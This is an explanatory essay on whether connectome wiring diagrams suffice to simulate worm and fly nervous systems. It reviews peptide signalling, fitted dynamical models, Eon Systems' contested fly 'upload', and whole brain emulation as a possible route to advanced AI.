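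Even with the shorter of the two limits studied in detail, the peptide map contains 34% of all possible connections, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic map. Only about 5% of the pairs of neurons with a peptide connection also have a chemical synapse. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, but they have strong peptide connections in both directions with the rest of the nervous system.

These peptide connections are possible signals that nobody has measured, and evidence from the pharynx suggests that the map overstates their effect over a few seconds. Neurons in the pharynx get at least 90% of their incoming peptide connections from outside it. If those connections were strong and fast, the pharynx should not stand out as a separate unit in recordings of signal flow, but it does. Peptides could still matter a great deal over minutes or hours, but Randi's 30-second windows were too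 short to show such slow effects.

In *Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling*, Sunil, Benali and Moutuou (2026) compared the peptide map with a mathematical estimate of how signals spread through the synapses. About 78% of the peptide connections fell into a group that depended little on the exact wiring and was rich in neurons that regulate states such as sleep and arousal. The analysis used no recordings, so it is best read as a hypothesis about what peptides do.

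The peptide map is strong evidence that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to simulate a worm. It is weaker evidence against Hayworth's position, because Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues assembled the map from general knowledge of each type of neuron. A modeller with a full structural scan of one worm could add the same peptide connections, but not how much peptide that particular worm's neurons were releasing.

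### Different groups, different hubs

Even if individual connections are hard to predict, the wiring might still show which neurons work together. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, tested this for 188 neurons in the head, using Randi's atlas for the signals. A statistical method that groups neurons with similar patterns of connection found 20 groups in the wiring and six in the signals.

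The groups mostly did not match. Their agreement scored 0.105 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. Forcing the method to find the same number of groups in both networks lowered the score further. The exception was the pharynx, which formed its own group in both, probably because it has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system.

The two networks also differed in their hubs. Dvali and colleagues looked in each for a "rich club", a set of highly connected neurons that also connect heavily with one another. The two clubs shared only AVEL and AVER, a pair of neurons involved in crawling backwards.

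The groups found from signalling could differ from those in the wiring diagram even if every signal travelled by synapse, because a signal that crosses two or three synapses can link neurons that the diagram places in different groups. Dvali and colleagues list such multi-step signalling among the likely causes of the difference, along with extrasynaptic signalling and synapses that do nothing under the conditions of the experiment.

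### A model that used the wires and worked

The best evidence for the importance of the map comes from the same laboratory. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a preprint from November 2024, Creamer, Leifer and Pillow fitted a new connectome-constrained model to recordings from the atlas. It is a linear dynamical system, which in its simplest form looks like this:

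*x*(*t* + 1) = *W* *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + noise

Here *x*(*t*) is the list of all the neurons' activity levels at time *t*, *u*(*t*) is the stimulation, and *W* is a table of weights. An entry in *W* can be nonzero only where the connectome has a synapse, and the fitting procedure sets the values of those entries.

Such a model can produce responses in neurons with no direct connection to the stimulated one. Suppose A connects to B with weight 0.5, B connects to C with weight 0.5, and A has no synapse onto C. If a pulse raises A to 1, B reaches 0.5 one step later and C reaches 0.25 a step after B. The responses that had looked like evidence against the wiring diagram may therefore be signals that passed through intermediate neurons in it.

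Creamer, Leifer and Pillow tested the model on worms they had left out of the fitting. It predicted the responses of individual neurons 92% as well as a second set of recordings would. The 92% is relative to that benchmark, not the share of predictions that were right, and the benchmark is itself imperfect because responses vary between worms and from trial to trial. If the second set of recordings scored 0.50 on some measure of agreement with the first, the model would score 0.46.

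The model also predicted the activity of neurons hidden from it, using the activity of the others. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers shuffled the connectome while keeping the same number of permitted connections. Adding connections that were not in the connectome did not improve the predictions.

The fitting method is probably part of the reason this worked when the 2023 fit had not. To simplify the calculation, Randi and colleagues had treated the network as linear and in a steady state, then put the resulting weights into a nonlinear simulation whose time constants were assumed. Creamer's team fitted a model of how activity changes over time and tested that same model. The scoring also differs. The 2023 comparison scored the model against a perfect 1, which no model can reach when the measurements are noisy, whereas the 92% is relative to the best score possible given the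 noise. The two numbers are therefore not on the same scale, and the improvement is smaller than a jump from below zero to 92% would suggest.

The finding about extra connections seems to suggest that extrasynaptic signalling plays a small role. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". But the test could miss extrasynaptic signals. No neuron in the worm is more than four steps from any other, so a fitted model can often reproduce the effect of an extrasynaptic signal by adjusting the weights along a wired route. It could then predict the response correctly but be wrong about the signal's route. Creamer also cautioned that extrasynaptic signalling may be very important for particular connections, and that differences between animals could hide some of it.

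The result makes the map's value hard to dispute. A random network with the same number of connections cannot produce this result, so the pattern of synapses carries information about how signals flow. This is much stronger evidence than the Lego robot's avoidance of walls. It does not refute Hendricks' narrower claim that the connectome is not enough, because the weights came from recordings of living brains. The map alone shows which entries in *W* are non-zero, but not their values.

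*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, which Manuel Beiran presented in 2024, supports the same conclusion with a theoretical analysis of artificial networks. A connectome alone often allows many different patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can show which one is correct. Without the connectome, the activity of the unrecorded neurons cannot be inferred successfully.

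The 92% also gives Hayworth some support, because weights learned from some worms predicted responses in others, as his argument requires. Hendricks did not suggest in his essay that this would work so well. However, the worms were genetically identical and nobody had trained them to differ, so the model predicted what worms have in common.

### From activity to behaviour

A worm simulation should eventually predict what the worm does, and models have only begun to approach this. One that comes fairly close, presented in the 2025 preprint *A data-driven biophysical network model*, simulates a core group of premotor neurons, whose activity accompanies crawling forward or reversing. The connectome sets the model's structure, while its physiological parameters come from whole-brain imaging and electrical recordings of single cells. More than a hundred sensory neurons and interneurons feed signals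 into the core group. Given realistic input, the model switches between forward and reversal activity at seemingly random times, much as the recorded neurons do.

The published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, adds a comparison with Randi's atlas. The modellers stimulated the core neurons one at a time and calculated how far each of the others moved from its resting level. Without any input, the network settled into a steady state in which forward neurons were more active than reversal neurons, so the core group is biased towards crawling forward. The model is a useful account of one decision, but somebody has to supply its input, so it cannot work out from a smell what the worm will do.

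Sar, Patton and colleagues, in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (September 2026), simulated 279 neurons using the wiring diagram of Varshney and colleagues and equations from an earlier model, without fitting the weights to recordings. They stimulated single neurons and grouped those whose simulated voltages moved together. Neurons for crawling fell largely into distinct groups, while those for sensing chemicals and touch were spread over several. Gap junctions shaped the groups strongly, which fits with Zimmer's finding that they predict shared activity a little better than chemical synapses do. The simulation predicts which neurons synchronise, but not movements that someone could check against a crawling worm. Sar and colleagues call the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour unresolved.

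### Worms that move, learn and get hungry

The atlas, and every model fitted to it, describes immobilised worms from a slow-moving strain. Even when free to crawl, these worms averaged 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that signals may travel differently in normal animals. They also stimulated one neuron at a time, so their data cannot show what happens when two inputs arrive together. Their sensor sat in the cell nucleus, so it gave one reading per neuron and would have missed the separate signals that Hendricks found in the two segments of RIA.

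Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured brain activity and behaviour together in worms that were free to move. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* reports that certain neurons change how they encode behaviour when the worm's state changes. A single fixed table of weights may not be able to reproduce this. Randi's recordings hint at the same problem, since for some pairs of neurons even the sign of the response varied between trials or animals. Leifer hopes to put worms into a particular state, such as hunger or arousal, and see how the signals change.

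Learning is harder to study with these methods because they average over many worms. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that a worm can learn within a minute-long trial. Averaging across trials can therefore blur the change a researcher wants to see. Neither Randi's team nor Creamer's ran the opposite-training test that sceptics of the Lego robot proposed in 2014.

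## 2024 to 2026: simulated flies, and brain emulation as a route to advanced AI

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation that correctly predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, even though the simulated neurons were very simple and the connection weights came from synapse counts. Wiring seemed to explain a good deal about a fly, and some people soon claimed that it could explain much more.

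On 8 March, Andregg (2026), chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the company had put Shiu's brain model in control of a simulated fly body. Andregg called the result "a real uploaded animal" and gave it a "behavior accuracy" of 91%, without saying how it was measured. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more cautious account. The brain model only issued commands, such as walking forward, turning or grooming, through a few chosen neurons, and controllers already trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. Eon's team had set the links between brain and body by hand, and warned readers not to take the fly as proof that structure alone is enough.

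Critics thought the announcement badly misleading. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning, told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026). Andregg stood by the claim, but said that uploading comes in different levels. Hayworth, who had defended mind uploading against Hendricks, was a private adviser to Eon. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he said he had told the company not to declare an upload without very good evidence. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" (The Transmitter, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

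### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that lifelike movement proves little. They simulated the worm's 302 neurons, with connection weights based on synapse counts, and randomly connected 148 sensors in a simulated fly body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs. The team trained only this network, using reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for bringing the simulated fly's joint movements closer to those recorded from walking flies.

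The hybrid walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. A worm has no legs, so its connectome cannot contain instructions for walking on six legs. Brunton and colleagues concluded that the trained network had produced the walking and that randomly connected neurons would have worked as well as the worm's. They did not run that comparison, which reviewers asked for in the comments eLife published with *The digital sphinx*. One reviewer also pointed out that crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuit may have supplied a useful rhythm.

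Even if it did, nobody would say that the team had copied a fly's brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original because the same internal processes cause the behaviour. The sphinx fails this test, but a video of it walking could not reveal that. A control with scrambled wiring would help, but neither Eon nor Brunton's team reported one.

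### An untrained fly

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, and their study is the strongest case so far for wiring alone. They simulated 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses from a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord. Eon's model had lacked the nerve cord, which is the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. Unlike Creamer's team with the worm, they fitted no parameters, taking the weights from synapse counts and the rest from Shiu's model.

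When a neuron in the simulation fires, it changes the input *g* to each of its partners by

Δ*g* = *s* × *n* × 0.275 millivolts

Here *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons, and *s* is +1 or −1 depending on whether the first neuron's transmitter excites or inhibits. Software predicts the transmitter from the electron micrographs. The second neuron fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. A spike arriving through 20 excitatory synapses adds 5.5 millivolts to *g*, but this input fades within milliseconds and the voltage responds slowly, so the voltage rises by less than 1 millivolt. It would take about 160 synapses for a single spike to make a resting neuron fire. Most neurons therefore fire only when many inputs arrive close together.

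The researchers stimulated 15 pathways with known functions, having written down the criteria for success beforehand. The signal had to reach its target and produce the expected effect. It also had to disappear when they randomly changed which neurons were connected, while keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs.

Seven pathways met every criterion. Sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, and bitter tastes suppressed that response, although the researchers had predicted that they would not. Two combinations of neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers escape. Another pathway activated the front legs, as it does when a fly grooms. The results for the last two pathways, which control steering, are less convincing. The criterion was more leg activity on the stimulated side, but this turns the simulated fly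 away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

The success with sugar was not quite an independent test, because Shiu's team had originally chosen the value of 0.275 so that sugar would activate the proboscis neuron. But they had used a different map to choose it, and changing the value by 30% made little difference.

### Finding the odour

Minnick and colleagues then gave the network a body and placed it in nine arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls. They simulated 20 flies, each with different random input.

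| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired at random | 18% |
| Mushroom body (a region for learning about smells) removed | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

In another test, the researchers recorded the leg commands from successful runs, then replayed them without sensory input after turning the fly's starting position by 30°. The fly reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when it started from the same position with its senses working. This shows that the fly was steering by what it sensed rather than following a route that happened to work. It does not show whether the wiring was responsible, which the comparison with the rewired fly tests.

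Two hand-written rules connected the brain to the body and did much of the computation. One converted odours and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons. The other converted the network's output into leg movements and also calculated which way to turn by comparing the odour on the fly's left and right. The brain's main contribution to following an odour was a single number, the valence, which is the activity of neurons that promote approach minus that of neurons that promote avoidance.

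If the valence is positive, the rule shortens the steps on the side where the odour is stronger by multiplying them by

1 − 0.8 × |*e*| × valence

where |*e*| runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when the odour differs more between the two sides. Suppose that |*e*| is 1. The intact fly's valence averaged 1.41, which would give a negative number, but the rule allows nothing below 0.3, so the steps shrink to 30% and the fly turns sharply towards the odour. In the rewired fly the valence was 0.11, so the steps shrink only to 91% and it barely turns.

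Minnick and colleagues also fixed the valence at 1.44 by hand. In a simpler arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body then found all three, and rewired flies found 2.55 on average. A constant could replace the entire region for this task. The difference between 95% and 18% therefore shows that the real wiring turns a smell into a strong signal to approach, and that scrambled wiring does not. That is an achievement for an untrained network, but it is far from computing a path to food.

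### What the fly's map left out

The other eight pathways failed or worked only under special conditions, and some of the reasons are similar to those on Hendricks' list. In a living fly, the giant fibre relies on a gap junction to activate the motor neuron for the escape jump. The map records only chemical synapses, and the 13 recorded there were too few to activate the motor neuron in the simulation. When the researchers added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the giant fibre activated it.

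The simulation also lacked background activity. Some steering neurons work by reducing activity in the legs on one side, but the simulated network was silent until stimulated, so these neurons had no activity to reduce. When the researchers added random background input to every neuron, stimulating the left DNa01, one of these steering neurons, reduced activity in the left legs, but stimulating the right DNa01 did not have the same effect on the right legs.

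The most serious errors were in the sense of smell. An odour activates 5 to 10% of a real fly's Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body. In the simulation it activated 68%. One reason was a neuron called APL, which normally inhibits the Kenyon cells. The software had predicted the wrong transmitter for it, so the simulated APL excited them. Correcting this lowered the figure only to 42%.

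The larger problem came from a class of excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell. In a living fly, much of their effect passes through electrical synapses. The simulation treated all their chemical synapses as full-strength excitation, which created a loop that kept two thirds of the Kenyon cells firing after the odour had gone. The researchers had to multiply the strength of these synapses by 0.15 to reduce the share of Kenyon cells firing to a realistic 6%.

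This correction mattered for learning. The team added a rule that weakened the Kenyon cells' output synapses when a simulated punishment signal arrived. Before training, every fly approached the odour, and after training none of the 20 reached it. But in the uncorrected network, punishment without the odour had the same effect, because the Kenyon cells were firing anyway. After the correction, the flies avoided the odour only if it had accompanied the punishment.

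Hendricks is right that the bare wiring diagram was not enough, but the repairs are the kind Hayworth had in mind. Biologists knew about the gap junction and APL's real transmitter from studying other flies, and the researchers chose 0.15 to match measurements from other flies too. None of the repairs required a recording from the fly whose brain was mapped. No one tested whether the simulation preserved anything that fly had learned.

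### Copying a brain without understanding it

People other than Hendricks made the link to AI, hoping that an intelligent machine could be built by copying a brain before anyone had worked out how intelligence works. This looked attractive in 2008 because emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success (Sandberg and Bostrom, *Whole Brain Emulation*, 2008). Sandberg and Bostrom argued that an emulation needs a database of the brain's small parts and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not a theory of why a piece of cortex is structured as it is. Similarly, a programmer can make an old game run on a new computer by reproducing the original machine's processor, without knowing anything about the game.

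They conceded that some understanding is necessary, if only to know which data matter and to test the result. In the fly simulation, for example, Minnick's team could tell that the 68% figure was wrong only because other biologists had measured what Kenyon cells normally do.

The plan also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. There must be some level of detail below which the particulars can be replaced by a simpler rule without changing what the brain does. They set out 11 levels, and estimated what a human brain would require at most of them:

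| Level | What the simulation adds | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spiking neurons and changing synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents, modulation states | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and transmitters | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Protein concentrations and gene expression | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
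| 9 | Where the complexes are in the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |

The fly simulations are roughly at level 4, though most of their synapses never change. Neuromodulation enters at level 5. Hendricks' account of memory involves processes at higher levels. Gene regulation belongs at level 7 and the placement of molecular complexes at level 9. Chemical modifications fit best at level 8, though the roadmap does not name them. Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough, but two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. If Hendricks is right and a simulation must track everything at level 9, it would need 100 million times as much computing power as one at level 5. On the roadmap's more optimistic forecast, a million-dollar machine could run a simulation at level 5 in 2033 and one at level 9 in 2063.

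But Hendricks could be right about memory without an emulation needing those computing resources. Suppose that learning depends on ten molecular quantities at each of the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses, and that each takes one byte to store. Storing them all would take 10¹⁶ bytes, or 10,000 terabytes, which only doubles the storage at level 5. It would be harder to find out which ten matter and then measure them in a scan.

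Readers of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued about whether such details average out in larger brains, which Hendricks had denied. One reader suggested that neurons become more interchangeable as their number grows, so the wiring explains more of the behaviour. Another replied that averaging removes only independent errors. A tiny dose of LSD has a large effect because it shifts signalling in the same direction at many synapses, and a simulation that left out an important molecule could go wrong in the same way. The first reader answered that such a mistake would show up even in a small group of neurons in a dish, where modellers could catch it. That is plausible for drugs but less so for memories, because neurons in a dish do not have the memories of the person whose brain is to be copied.

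### Present limits, and another attempt at the worm

Researchers cannot yet supply the data for any of these levels in a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The most complete recordings covered about half of the worm's neurons and 80% of a young zebrafish's brain. In mice, researchers could record about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain.

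Mapping has progressed faster. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish maps. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain, which has nearly 100 billion neurons, would cost close to $10 trillion, and the images would fill at least 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes). *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) described the largest brain map so far, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. For simulation, Zanichelli and colleagues considered computer memory and the links between processors a tighter limit than processing speed, and a shortage of data a more basic limit. Most models still left out neuromodulation. Shiu is one of the report's five authors, so this assessment comes partly from someone who wants emulation to succeed.

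Several researchers now propose to simulate the worm again, this time measuring what earlier attempts had to guess. In a 2025 essay for Asterisk, a researcher working on such a simulation says the earlier attempts failed because they came too early, when biologists measured neurons' electrical properties with electrodes and could manage only about three neurons at a time. The essay proposes recording whole-brain activity in thousands of worms and using machine learning to work out the strength of every connection. It also cites a failed prediction that gives reason for caution. In 2011, David Dalrymple, who ran the NemaLoad project, wrote that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still open in 2020.

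The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* sets out a more ambitious plan to measure activity, wiring and molecules in the same worms. Researchers would first stimulate and record the neurons, much as Randi's team did. They would then use expansion microscopy, which swells the preserved tissue until a light microscope can show its synapses and labelled molecules. To test the resulting model, they might remove an ion channel in the simulation, predict the effect, and make the same change in a living worm.

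Davy Deng, a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT who works on a similar plan, draws nearly the same lesson from the worm as Hendricks did. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Deng says the failures show a wiring diagram alone "does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain". Deng proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Hendricks had already conceded that simulating a worm is possible in principle, so a successful simulation would not refute him.

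Nobody can record a whole human brain this way, because light penetrates less than a millimetre into tissue with current techniques. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn from small animals how structure and molecules determine function, then apply those rules to scans of larger brains. This adds molecules to Hayworth's earlier proposal, and it works only if the same rules hold in larger brains.

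### One person's mind, or any mind

How much Hendricks' argument matters for AI depends on what the emulation is for. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished an emulation that behaves and learns like a typical member of the species from one that keeps most of a particular individual's memories and skills. Uploading requires the second kind, but a brain-like AI could be the first kind and learn from its own experience. Hendricks' claims about engrams would then mostly not apply, since there would be no old memories to preserve.

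Hendricks' points about synapses and neuromodulation would still apply. A generic brain also needs realistic weights, signs and learning rules, and the fly's Kenyon cells show what can happen when a few of these are wrong. A generic emulation would not necessarily take less computation to run, because it avoids reading one particular brain's contents but still has to simulate how brains work. John Fiala, who proposed the roadmap's levels, thought that level 4 might capture what is specific to an individual, but that a full account of how neurons compute would probably need level 6 or deeper.

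Companies built today's leading AI systems without emulating a brain, so even if Hendricks is entirely right, his argument rules out only one route to advanced AI. Some people now value emulation for a different reason. Andregg argues that uploaded people could keep pace with superintelligent AI and would be "aligned", meaning they would have human values, because they would keep their own memories, relationships and moral intuitions. That requires a faithful copy of an individual, so Hendricks' doubts about engrams apply fully. An emulation that lost those memories might still be intelligent, but there would be much less reason to trust it to have the values of the person it came from.
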